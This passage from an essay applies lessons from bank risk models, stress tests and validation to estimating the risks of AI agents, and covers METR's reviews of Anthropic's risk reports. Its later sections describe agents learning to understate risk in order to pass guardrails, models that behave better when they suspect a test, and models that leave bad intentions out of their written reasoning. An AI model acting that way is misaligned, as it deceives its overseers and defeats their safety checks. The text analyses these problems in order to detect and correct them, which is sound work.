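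The link between low capital and lower risk estimates remained when Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time, in case banks with little capital were less cautious, and when they allowed for the share of loans each bank joined, in case those banks were pickier. They did not compare the estimates with actual defaults, so they could show which banks gave lower estimates but not whose estimates were wrong. Some of the banks were still in a trial period, when the estimates did not yet determine how much capital they had to hold.

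Plosser and Santos found that low capital had a stronger effect on estimates for risky borrowers, but Behn and colleagues found the largest relative errors for safe borrowers. Both teams attribute their results to the same curve in the capital formula, so neither pattern by itself is strong evidence of a motive.

### The London Whale

None of these researchers could observe a bank deciding to lower an estimate, but a US Senate subcommittee came closer. Its 2013 report, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, drew on the bank's internal e-mails and recorded calls. JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. Its London traders, including one nicknamed the London Whale, built up enormous positions in credit derivatives, whose value depends on whether companies default. The positions lost about $6.2 billion in 2012.

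In January of that year, the office exceeded its VaR limit of $95 million and pushed the whole bank over its limit of $125 million. The chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and the chief risk officer approved a temporary increase to $140 million for the bank. Meanwhile, the office pressed for approval of a new VaR model. When the model took effect at the end of the month, the office's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million. That ended the breach and gave the traders room to add to their positions, which grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first quarter.

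The bank's Model Review Group had approved the new model even though staff had to copy data into its spreadsheets by hand. JPMorgan's own task force later found that the reviewers had required little backtesting and that pressure to end the breach may have hurried them. The analyst who developed the model had never built one for VaR before. One spreadsheet divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which roughly halved the volatility it measured. In May the bank withdrew the model and restated the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

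The spreadsheet error looks like an accident, and the office had begun work on the model before the breach. Even so, incentives can affect which accidental errors get caught. The traders had no reason to look for this one, because it halved VaR and so resolved the breach. If it had doubled VaR instead, the breach would have become worse and they would have searched for the cause.

### When many banks act on one model

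Danielsson and Shin call risk endogenous when it comes from how people in a market react to one another. They compare it to London's Millennium Bridge, which swayed when it opened in 2000 because pedestrians adjusted their steps to its movement and so made it sway more. Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand describe this feedback as built into the financial system, although an outside shock may start it.

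Suppose ten banks each hold $1 billion of the same bond. Its daily volatility is 1%, and each bank is exactly at its VaR limit of $23.3 million. They all estimate volatility with the moving average that gives the latest day a weight of 6%. Each $1 billion of sales pushes the price down by 2%.

One day the price falls by 3%. The volatility estimate rises to 1.22%, so a bank can hold only $822 million of the bond within its limit. Its holding is now worth $970 million, so it sells $148 million. All ten banks do the same, and the price falls by another 3%. That raises measured volatility again, so each bank sells a further $75 million, and the price falls by another 1.5%. The selling then stops, with the price 7.3% below where it began. If only one bank had followed the rule, the total fall would have been 3.3%.

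Every bank in this example reports honestly and reduces its risk when its model requires it. The banks could not have foreseen the spiral from their past data, because no such spiral would have occurred before they all adopted the model. *Asset Price Dynamics with Value-at-Risk Constrained Traders* (Zigrand, Danielsson and Shin, 2001) found in simulations of a whole market that widespread VaR limits made prices lower and more volatile, with deeper and longer slumps. The size of the effect depends on the simulations' assumptions, just as the result in this example depends on the assumed 2%.

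### Agents and developers facing a threshold

An agent can suffer from the optimizer's curse without intending to mislead. It is enough that the agent has several possible plans, its risk estimates are noisy, and a rule favours low estimates. Coding agents' overconfidence has mostly been measured on assigned tasks, so those measurements don't show how much choosing among plans would add to it.

An agent could also under-report risk without planning to deceive. Suppose a training program rewards completed tasks, and a guardrail blocks any action the agent rates as high-risk. Attempts in which the agent happens to state a low risk will earn more reward, so training will make the agent state low risks more often. Hathidara's experiment showed that rewards for accuracy can greatly change an agent's stated confidence. Rewards for getting permission would probably push stated risks down, though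 this is an inference from that result.

The German study suggests a way to test whether an agent's risk estimates are distorted when they decide what it may do. A developer could ask the agent to estimate the risk of the same actions under two conditions, one in which it may proceed only if its estimate is below a threshold and one in which the estimate has no effect. Lower estimates in the first condition would show that the threshold distorts them, but not whether the agent knows the risk is higher than it reports. If estimates clustered just below the threshold, and the cluster moved when the developer moved the threshold, that would also suggest distortion.

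Selection can affect developers' estimates too. A company might test several versions of a model, or several ways of estimating its risk, and release the model when one result falls below the limit in its safety policy. If the bank studies are a guide, companies will be most tempted to understate risk when they are short of money or behind their competitors. That is also an inference, and it will be harder to test than it was for banks, because Begley and colleagues could count exceptions within a quarter, whereas an estimate of catastrophic risk may go unchecked for years.

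Feedback would require many agents or companies to rely on the same estimate. If thousands of agents honestly judged one data centre the safest place to move their files during an outage, they could overload it together. A company acting honestly might also respond to a guardrail's low scores by removing the human reviewers who had kept the harm low.

### Rewarding honest probabilities

Scoring rules that favour honest forecasts, such as the Brier score, are called proper. The logarithmic score is also proper. Its penalty is −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. An agent that puts the chance of harm at 1 in 10,000 receives a penalty of 0.0001 if no harm occurs and 9.2 if it does.

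A proper score guarantees honesty only if the forecaster cares about nothing else. Suppose an action has a true risk of 1 in 1,000, the threshold for permission is just above 1 in 10,000, and a completed task earns one point. An honest agent is refused permission and earns nothing, while an agent that states 1 in 10,000 earns the point and loses an average of 0.0093 points to the scoring penalty. To make honesty the better policy, the developer would have to multiply the penalty by more than 107, and a single harmful outcome would then cancel the points from about 990 completed tasks.

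Even that penalty applies only after harm occurs. There is a 61% chance that 500 such tasks cause no harm, in which case the agent that understates its risk scores far better. And when the guardrail blocks an action, there is no outcome to score, so an agent whose estimates are too high never learns that they are.

Plosser and Santos cite the economists Kaplow and Shavell, who showed that people report their own violations only if the expected punishment for hiding them is larger than the cost of reporting. If one in ten of a company's understatements comes to light, the penalty has to be more than ten times the gain. For a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, no fine can be large enough, because the company can't pay it.

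A developer can avoid part of the problem by rewarding the estimator only for accuracy, not for completing the task. The developer can also score estimates of milder failures, which happen often enough for the penalties to matter, but an agent that learns to estimate those honestly may still be careless when estimating the risk of disasters.

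## Stress tests of the estimate

Scores and penalties can correct a risk estimate only after outcomes are known, which is too late if the outcome is a disaster. Analysts can run a stress test without waiting for outcomes, by specifying a severe scenario and working out what would happen in it, whatever its probability.

Suppose an analyst stress-tests portfolio B, which has a VaR of $2 million. The analyst chooses a scenario, such as a stock market crash, and works out what each holding would lose. If the losses total $50 million and the bank has $19 million of capital against the portfolio, it would be $31 million short. The bank can then raise more capital or get rid of the contract that requires it to pay out in a crash, without having to decide whether such a crash happens once in four years or once in forty.

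When a stress test leaves out the probability of a scenario such as a crash, the bank can't tell from the result how much protection is worth paying for. It could hardly do business if it held enough capital for every scenario someone can imagine. The result still depends on a model, because the bank has to estimate its losses from the crash.

In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst changes one assumption at a time and records how much the result shifts. Coval and colleagues doubled the assumed chance of default on the bonds behind a CDO and found that a middle tranche's expected payout halved.

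A reverse stress test starts from ruin and works back to the conditions that would cause it. For portfolio B, the analyst would ask how the bank could lose more than $19 million in a day. Only one of the 1,000 listed results is that bad, so the analyst would quickly find the crash contract.

### Why banks' own tests were too mild

Large banks had run stress tests for years before 2007. In *Why banks failed the stress test*, Haldane (2009), then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, gives his account of why the tests gave so little warning. Before the crisis, the Bank and Britain's financial regulator had asked a group of banks which scenarios they routinely tested, and the banks described very mild ones.

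One banker explained that staff had no incentive to show their managers a severe scenario. In such a shock, they would lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs, and the government would have to rescue the bank anyway. This is a single anecdote, but it fits what the officials saw later. When they asked banks to test a scenario like the recession then under way, some replied that it would take months. Haldane concluded that banks had used stress tests as "regulatory camouflage", to manage their regulators rather than their risk.

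He also blames disaster myopia, the tendency to think a disaster less likely the longer ago the last one happened. British rules required banks to simulate a once-in-25-years stress. In 2007, the worst figure for economic growth in the previous 25 years was −1.4%. In records going back to 1857, the average once-in-25-years figure was −3.8%. UBS's stress tests drew on an even shorter period, five years of growth.

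A bank also struggles to see how other banks' problems would affect it. Haldane calculated that the VaR of a typical large British bank rose by about 40% if he assumed that other banks were in trouble at the same time. He wanted supervisors to set common scenarios and then run a second round, in which each bank's response to the first round adds to the stress on the others. The second round could reveal a spiral, such as ten banks selling the same bond because their VaR limits require it.

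### The US bank test of 2009

In February 2009, US supervisors began testing the 19 largest banking companies, which held two thirds of the banking system's assets. The Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) calls the test a "what-if" exercise and says its figures are not forecasts. Supervisors set one scenario that followed the consensus of economic forecasters and another with a deeper, longer recession.

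Supervisors gave every bank the same ranges of likely losses, such as 21% to 28% on subprime mortgages in the worse scenario. Each bank then estimated its own losses and could depart from the ranges if it had evidence. The supervisors checked these estimates against independent benchmarks and published their own figures for each bank.

Under the most demanding requirement, a bank had to come through the worse scenario with common equity, the ordinary shareholders' money, above 4% of its assets, with riskier assets counting for more. Suppose a bank has $1 trillion of assets on this measure and $50 billion of common equity. If it loses $80 billion in that scenario, and its earnings and reserves absorb $50 billion of the loss, its equity falls to $20 billion. It needs $40 billion, so it has to raise $20 billion.

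In the worse scenario, the 19 banks together would lose $599 billion over two years, and earnings and reserves would absorb $363 billion of that. The banks would lose 9.1% of their loans, more than US commercial banks had lost in any two years since 1920. All 19 had met the regulatory minimum for capital at the end of 2008, but ten turned out to need a total of $185 billion more. By the time the results came out in May, asset sales, changes to the banks' share capital and good first-quarter earnings had reduced this to $75 billion.

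The ten banks had a month to write a plan and until early November to carry it out. The US Treasury was ready to provide capital to any that couldn't raise it privately. According to the Federal Reserve, almost all of the ten raised enough from private investors after it published the results.

Most assessments credit the test with helping to stabilise the financial system. Investors had been assuming the worst because many banks couldn't credibly explain how exposed they were to bad mortgages, according to a speech reprinted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025). In a speech published by the Federal Reserve (2013), Ben Bernanke, then its chairman, called the test one of the critical turning points in the crisis and said it had given investors credible information about the losses to expect.

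But investors also knew that the Treasury would provide capital if necessary, so it is hard to tell how much the information achieved by itself. The return of confidence shows that investors believed the loss estimates and that the banks could act on them, but it doesn't prove that the estimates were accurate.

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

The US government had tied capital to a stress test once before, with a much worse outcome. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, government-sponsored companies that buy or guarantee home loans, held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of them by mid-2008. From 2002, their regulator tested every quarter whether they had enough capital to survive ten years of stress in the housing and bond markets. Prominent economists concluded that the risk of insolvency for a company that met this standard was "effectively zero".

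Both companies reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters it was in force. In September 2008 the government took them over as insolvent, and they eventually needed $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

*The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) reconstructed the test for 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three quarters of the companies' business. The regulator had published every scenario, equation and parameter. It had fitted its model to mortgages made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated it.

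In 2007 and 2008 the model predicted that about 0.5% of the mortgages would default within two years. The true figures were 2% and 2.5%, four to five times as high. The researchers had given the model the actual path of house prices and interest rates, so these errors came from the model, not from a mild scenario.

A second version of the model, re-estimated every quarter on the latest seven years of data, roughly halved the errors after 2006. In the old data, people who had borrowed more than 90% of their home's value were about four times as likely to default as those who had borrowed less than 60%. By the end of 2008, they were 16 times as likely. A third version added information such as local unemployment and borrowers' credit scores. The table shows the results each version would have produced under the regulator's own scenario.

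| Version of the model | Losses first exceed the 0.45% legal minimum for capital | Projected losses at the time of the takeover |
|---|---|---|
| As published | Third quarter of 2008 | 0.51% |
| Re-estimated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | 1.7% |
| Re-estimated, with more information | Second quarter of 2007 | 3.7% |

House prices in the scenario fell by 11%, compared with 18% in the real crash. They also rose slightly for the first two and a half years, although mortgages are most likely to default when they are fairly new. With the real fall in prices, the best version of the model would have given a warning in the third quarter of 2006, two years before the takeover. Frame and colleagues criticise the early rise in prices, but they don't think the test was flawed just because the real crash was worse, since protecting the companies against any possible crash might have cost more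 than it was worth.

The test also covered only the loans that the companies already had. More than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 were made in 2006 and 2007, so a test in 2005 could not have included them. Even the improved models implied that the companies could have survived the same crash two years earlier with no capital, which the researchers find implausible.

### Publishing the supervisor's model

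The law required that anyone with the right data be able to repeat the Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac stress test, and that the regulator invite public comment on its rules. These requirements made every change to the model slow and costly, which Frame and colleagues think helps explain why the regulator never updated it. They also think publication would have let the companies take risks the model captured poorly. But even with a secret model, the regulator might have hesitated to make the test harder, because Congress controlled its budget and both companies had powerful allies there.

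Regulators and banks in the United States are having a similar argument. The Federal Reserve stress-tests large banks every year with its own models and uses the results to set part of their capital requirement, called the stress capital buffer. Industry groups sued in December 2024 for more openness and a say in the rules. The Federal Reserve (2025) then proposed to publish its models' equations, variables, coefficients, assumptions and limitations, and to invite comments every year. GRIP's *Fed votes to publish supervisory stress test models* reports that banks welcomed the plan, while critics feared it would help banks game the test.

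Outsiders who can read a stress test model's equations may find errors like the one in JPMorgan's VaR spreadsheet, and a bank that can predict its result can plan its capital better. But suppose the model assumes that two kinds of loan would each lose 5% in a recession, when one would really lose 10% and pays more interest for that reason. A bank that can read the model can move money into the riskier loans without needing more capital. If many banks do this, the model's mistake becomes a risk to all of them.

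In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) adopted scenarios for that year's stress test much like those it had published for comment in October. It also kept banks' existing capital buffers until 2027 so that it could consider comments on its models before calculating new buffers. Barr (2026) voted against the extension as a member of the Federal Reserve's board. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, he argued that the comment process was already making the tests stagnate and that recent changes to the models had made the tests milder.

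*Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the banks' total capital fell less in that June's test than in any year since a 2020 reform. This is consistent with Barr's complaint about milder models, but the banks may also have been safer or have used the months since October to prepare. The result alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

The Federal Reserve's board approved the final stress test rules by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a Chinese-language report by 鲍, gives more detail. The Federal Reserve will invite comments every year on its scenarios and on major changes to its models. From 2028 it will base each bank's buffer on the average of two years' results. It expects the changes to halve the year-to-year swings in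 capital requirements without much effect on their overall level.

Barr cast the only vote against the changes and warned that they would significantly weaken the tests. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official, proposes that the Federal Reserve stop using the tests to set capital and instead use them flexibly to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. One of the new rules does make preparation harder, because banks with large trading businesses will face two different market shocks each year and the Federal Reserve will count whichever causes the larger loss.

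### Changing the conditions of an agent's task

A developer can stress-test an AI agent's risk estimate by changing the conditions of a task and checking whether the estimate rises when the true risk does. In a simulated system, the developer sets the true risk, so they don't have to wait for a real disaster to learn it.

To test the agent that wants to delete a database labelled as a test copy, the developer builds a simulation in which 1% of these labels are wrong and backups fail 2% of the time. If the agent deletes every database with the label, each deletion has a 0.02% chance (1% × 2%) of permanently losing live data. The developer then rewords the request, switches off the backups, and finally makes the labels less reliable. The agent can see each change. The stated risks in the table are invented to show how such a test might turn out.

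| Conditions | True risk | Risk the agent states |
|---|---|---|
| Original task | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| Same task in different words | 0.02% | 0.5% |
| No backups | 1% | 0.1% |
| No backups, and 20% of labels wrong | 20% | 2% |

The agent overstates the risk by a factor of five in the original task, but understates it by a factor of ten in the worst conditions. A developer who tested only the original task would think the estimates were safe, much as supervisors might have thought of banks' VaRs before 2007. The agent also changes its estimate in response to wording that doesn't affect the risk, yet ignores the loss of the backups, even though that loss makes the risk 50 times as high.

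The developer can summarise the response in one number:

responsiveness = log(change in stated risk)/log(change in true risk)

Both changes are ratios. A responsiveness of 1 means the stated risk rises in proportion to the true risk, and 0 means it doesn't rise at all. Between the first row and the last, the true risk rises by a factor of 1,000 and the stated risk by a factor of 20, so the responsiveness is 0.43. Good responsiveness doesn't guarantee accurate estimates, because an agent that always understates the risk tenfold would still score 1.

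Raising the stakes needs more care, because it can make an accident worse without making it more likely. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, offer a way to separate the two. They are researchers in the Federal Reserve System who adapt banks' methods for credit risk and stress testing to AI agents, and they write the expected harm from an agent as a product:

expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

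An action's blast radius is how much it can reach. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking a harmful action that costs $100 for each customer whose records it can access. The expected harm is $100 if the agent can access 1,000 customers' records and $100,000 if it can access a million, although the probability is the same. A developer should therefore ask the agent for the probability and the size of the harm separately, and check that only the size changes when the agent's access does.

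Nagaraj and Lee also show that when many agents share one underlying model, adding more agents can't remove the risk of a fault that affects all of them. A stress test should therefore include scenarios that affect every agent at once, such as a software update that changes how companies label their databases. Their paper is a mathematical proposal with illustrative numbers, and they call calibrating it to real deployments the "central open problem".

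In a coding experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, an instruction to look for bugs lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates almost equally for good and bad patches. This suggests that the wording of an instruction can affect a model's estimates more than the quality of the work does.

The failures at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac suggest that the developer should repeat the tests whenever the model changes, and include the tools and tasks the agent will soon have as well as its current ones. Forecasts that extrapolate from a sample of today's prompts assume that conditions won't change, so they can't replace such tests.

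### Working back from a catastrophe

For a reverse stress test, the developer might start from the permanent loss of every customer record. This would happen only if the agent had permission to delete the live database and mistook it for a copy, no reviewer stopped it, and no backup survived. Suppose the agent has the permission, the chance of a mistake is 1%, reviewers miss 10% of such mistakes, and backups fail 2% of the time. If these failures are independent, the chance of losing every record is 1 in 50,000.

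The developer then looks for one fault that could cause several of the failures. If the agent's account also controls the backups, a single command might delete the data and the backups, which raises the chance of losing both to 1 in 1,000. An agent that multiplied the three figures to estimate the risk would miss this. The developer can describe the shared account to the agent and check whether its estimate rises about fiftyfold.

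A search for ways an agent could cause a catastrophe will find only those that someone thinks of. Starting from the outcome still helps, because people who start from the agent's usual tasks tend to think of its usual mistakes. A bank that had asked in 2006 what could cost it $20 billion would have had to look at its largest holdings, including those its risk reports left out.

### Models that suspect a test

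All of these tests assume that an agent behaves and estimates risk in a test as it would in real use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that this assumption has become less safe because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Developers could therefore miss dangerous capabilities before release.

A developer can also misread a good result. A new model might misbehave in 4% of tests, down from 40% for the previous version, but mention more often that it could be in a test. The lower rate could then reflect a real improvement, greater caution during tests, or both. A model that believes it is in a test may still behave normally.

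If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, testing can greatly understate how often it does harm. Suppose a model does something harmful in 0.1% of cases when it suspects a test and in 5% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of test cases, the developer will measure a harm rate of about 0.3%. If it suspects one in only 10% of its real work, the true rate will be about 4.5%, fifteen times as high. Only 40 of every 1,000 test cases would show how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. Even if it did no harm in any of those 40, the developer could say with 95% confidence only that its harm rate in such cases is below about 7%.

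An agent's risk estimates can also mislead if it suspects it is being tested. If it realises that a database is part of a simulation, it can correctly say that deleting the database will harm nobody, but this doesn't show what it would estimate for a live one. Another agent might state higher risks in a test because it expects testers to reward caution. The developer therefore can't correct for suspicion by adding a margin unless it has measured which way suspicion moves the estimates.

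Banks that know a stress scenario in advance can also prepare for it, but doing so may reduce their real risk. A bank that sells risky property loans before a test that simulates a property crash will lose less in a real one, as long as it doesn't buy the loans back. By contrast, an agent that is careful only when it suspects a test reduces no risk. Supervisors also know when banks have seen the scenario, whereas developers have to infer from what a model writes whether it suspects a test, and the model may not write everything that affects its behavior.

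Developers can use records from real use to check whether an agent states different risks there than in tests. If its stated risk of deleting a database averages 2% in tests but 0.2% in real use, on equally dangerous tasks, the developer should not rely on the test results.

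## Independent validation and audit

People who build a risk estimate and then test it themselves are likely to overlook the same things both times. Banks therefore ask a separate group, called validators, to examine a model's reasoning, data and results and decide whether the model is fit for its use. AI developers have started to invite outside reviewers to examine their risk reports in a similar way, but under much looser rules.

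### What a validator does

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which took effect in April 2026, divides validation into three parts. Validators examine the reasoning behind the model, including its data and assumptions. They compare its results with real outcomes, for example by backtesting. They also keep monitoring the model, because changes in markets, products or customers can make it unsuitable.

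Suppose a validator examines the 99% VaR of portfolio B, which can lose $50 million in a crash. They would find the crash contract in the holdings and see that a 99% VaR can't reflect the size of its loss. Backtesting would probably miss this, because a year of trading has a 78% chance of passing without the large loss. Monitoring would have to cover the holdings as well as the VaR, since the bank could sell ten more such contracts and barely change the VaR. The validator might approve the model for setting daily trading limits but reject it for deciding how much capital the bank needs to survive a crash.

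Finding a flaw achieves little if nobody has to fix it, so regulators ask for effective challenge, which is critical review by people with the skill, independence and standing to get a model changed. UBS's internal auditors spotted the danger in senior CDO tranches before the financial crisis, but the analysis that followed came too late to change anything.

Four groups share the work of keeping a bank's models sound.

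| Group | Its job | What it might do about portfolio B |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Build and test the model | Calculate a VaR of $2 million |
| Validators | Decide whether the model is fit for its use | Report that VaR leaves out the size of the crash loss |
| Internal audit | Check that validation is rigorous and that the bank follows its own policies | Ask whether anyone acted on the validators' report |
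| Supervisors | Protect depositors and the financial system | Demand more capital or withdraw permission to use the model |

Internal auditors generally don't repeat the validators' calculations. They need to know whether the validators had the data, time and authority to do the job properly.

### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued their first joint guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7, in April 2011. It described effective challenge and the three parts of validation. Validators were generally supposed to have no role in developing or using the model and no stake in whether it was found valid. Banks were supposed to review each model at least once a year.

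SR 26-2 replaced it on 17 April 2026. The agencies wanted to tailor the guidance to each bank's size and use of models, according to the Federal Reserve's introductory letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They kept effective challenge and all three parts of validation, but they no longer ask for a yearly review, and they judge validation by its rigour "rather than on organizational structure". The new text is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the model risk handbook that OCC examiners had used.

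A bank that ignores SR 26-2 will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. The agencies adopted the same position on guidance in general in 2021, so this is less of a change than it sounds. They can still act if poor control of models leads a bank to break the law or behave unsafely.

SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI and leaves banks to choose suitable controls for them. The agencies promised to request information on banks' use of AI "in the near future", but in June Quartz (2026) still described the request as planned. Pape (2026) reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that by September state attorneys general were urging Congress to take the opposite approach to the agencies' exclusion of agentic AI.

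That autumn the OCC (2026) published a framework to help its examiners assess banks' use of generative and agentic AI, which it calls "Super Intelligence", following an executive order. Examiners should mainly consider what could go wrong, however simple or advanced the technology is. For example, a simple program that can make payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Uses with more serious consequences may need more independent validation. The framework guides examiners' judgement and doesn't require a bank to validate an agent's estimate of its own errors.

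British guidance is stricter in some respects. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises UK banks, issued *Model risk management principles for banks* in 2023. The principles took effect in May 2024 and apply to banks permitted to set capital with their own models. Each bank must make a named senior manager responsible for model risk, and independent validation is one of the five principles. The authority did not exclude AI, and its definition of a model includes methods that output a description instead of a number.

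### How much a validator's approval is worth

Evidence that validation makes bank models more accurate is mostly indirect. Researchers can't easily compare validated models with unvalidated ones, because banks validate the models that matter most and there is no record of how rejected models would have performed. Approval doesn't guarantee accuracy. JPMorgan's reviewers approved the VaR model with the faulty spreadsheet about nine months after SR 11-7 came out.

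The evidence is better for some of the things validators do. Frame and colleagues re-estimated the mortgage model used to test Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and roughly halved its errors after 2006. Berkowitz and O'Brien compared banks' VaRs with a simple GARCH model and found that the banks' figures responded too slowly to volatility. But these researchers worked with hindsight and didn't have to persuade anyone to change a model that still seemed to work.

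Even a good validator leaves considerable doubt about a very small risk estimate. Suppose one model in ten has a serious flaw, and a validator catches 60% of the flawed models and never rejects a sound one. The validator passes 90 sound models and four flawed ones out of every 100, so a model that passes still has a 4.3% chance of a serious flaw.

Suppose such a model estimates the risk of a disaster at 1 in 1,000,000, and the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if the model were flawed. Using Ord and colleagues' formula, a reader should put the risk at about 1 in 10,000 before validation and 1 in 23,000 after it. Validation cuts the reader's estimate by more than half, but that estimate is still over forty times the model's.

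### Anthropic's pilot report and its two reviews

In October 2025 Anthropic published a trial version of the kind of risk report that its safety policy would require for more capable models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would act on its own against its developer's intentions and so contribute to a later catastrophe. It concluded that this risk was "very low, but not fully negligible". No release depended on the conclusion, because Anthropic (2025) had decided that Opus 4 was below the relevant capability threshold.

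The argument rested on the claims that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same across conversations. The report then went through nine ways a model might contribute to a catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of later models or sabotaging safety research.

Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team reviewed the report, checking facts and reanalysing many of the results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, also reviewed it. METR had no financial relationship with Anthropic, according to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about the project. Both groups agreed that the risk was very low but disputed parts of the argument.

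METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes in unusual detail what an outside reviewer could see. METR read the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review and samples of test data. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that nobody had trained the model to make its written reasoning look innocent. METR then wanted to ask employees the same questions before they saw the company's answers, but it had interviewed only one by publication. It couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

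The list of assumptions led to the most important correction. Anthropic first replied that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. This mattered because a model that loses reward for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out, and Anthropic relied partly on that reasoning to detect misbehavior. Anthropic revised the report and changed how it trained later models.

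METR still had three significant objections to the final version. It thought a model could pursue a bad goal without writing it down, much as a person acts on instinct. It also thought Opus 4 might recognise tests more easily than Anthropic assumed, which would make its good behavior in them less reassuring. Finally, Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage. METR's final review listed three significant and nine minor issues, down from six and 17 in an earlier draft.

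A bank would classify most of this review as an examination of the reasoning. Little of it compared predictions with outcomes, and METR recommended that Anthropic document incidents more thoroughly and predict its models' performance in advance. Both would give later reviewers something to check. Stating the risk as a probability would also help, because one person may use "very low" to mean 1 in 1,000 and another to mean 1 in a million.

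### What reviewers found in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating research and development. METR (2026) replied in May that the evidence did not adequately support this. METR criticised the small sample and the wording of the questions in Anthropic's survey of how its staff used the model. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one, whereas a bank has to count a day with missing data as an exception.

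METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and other evidence since the model's release supported that conclusion. A reviewer who reported only whether the conclusion was right would have hidden the argument's weakness. The next report might reuse the argument for a more capable model, when the other evidence might no longer support the conclusion.

Also in February, METR began a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents the results. A reviewer that sees several companies can compare their assumptions, as the Basel Committee did in 1994 when it gave fifteen banks the same portfolio.

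Anthropic published its *Risk Report* in August 2026, and METR wrote outside reviews of two of its sections. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers the section on misaligned models, relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

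METR had much more information for the second review, which covered the section on automated research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that from August to October, METR saw test scores for unreleased models and internal data on training, and interviewed researchers. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models itself.

The main question was how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own progress. The public version of the August report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative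 than "less than two".

The factor of two mattered because of a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the threshold applies if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra notes that Anthropic said in a securities filing that same week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold because of the progress it expected from future models.

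An estimate of 1.97 against a threshold of 2 is to be expected if people shade their estimates to stay below a limit, but also if they estimate honestly and the true figure is close to 2. A single case can't show which happened. The difference between the public and private wording is easier to judge, because readers of the public version did not learn how close the company thought it was to the threshold, or how unsure it was.

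METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives only a rough estimate. Most of METR's team thought that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times as fast. Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers go faster. METR could say where the redactions mattered to its conclusions but not what they hid. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement, though this is still better than relying on Anthropic's alone.

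### What the law requires an outsider to check

An auditor can check whether a developer did what its own safety framework promised, or whether the developer's risk estimate is right. At UBS, an auditor doing only the first check could have confirmed that staff correctly applied the bank's treatment of AAA tranches without noticing that the treatment was wrong.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and say how much outside evaluators were involved, though they don't have to use any. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the state could sue over a dishonest estimate, but nobody is required to check the estimate before the release.

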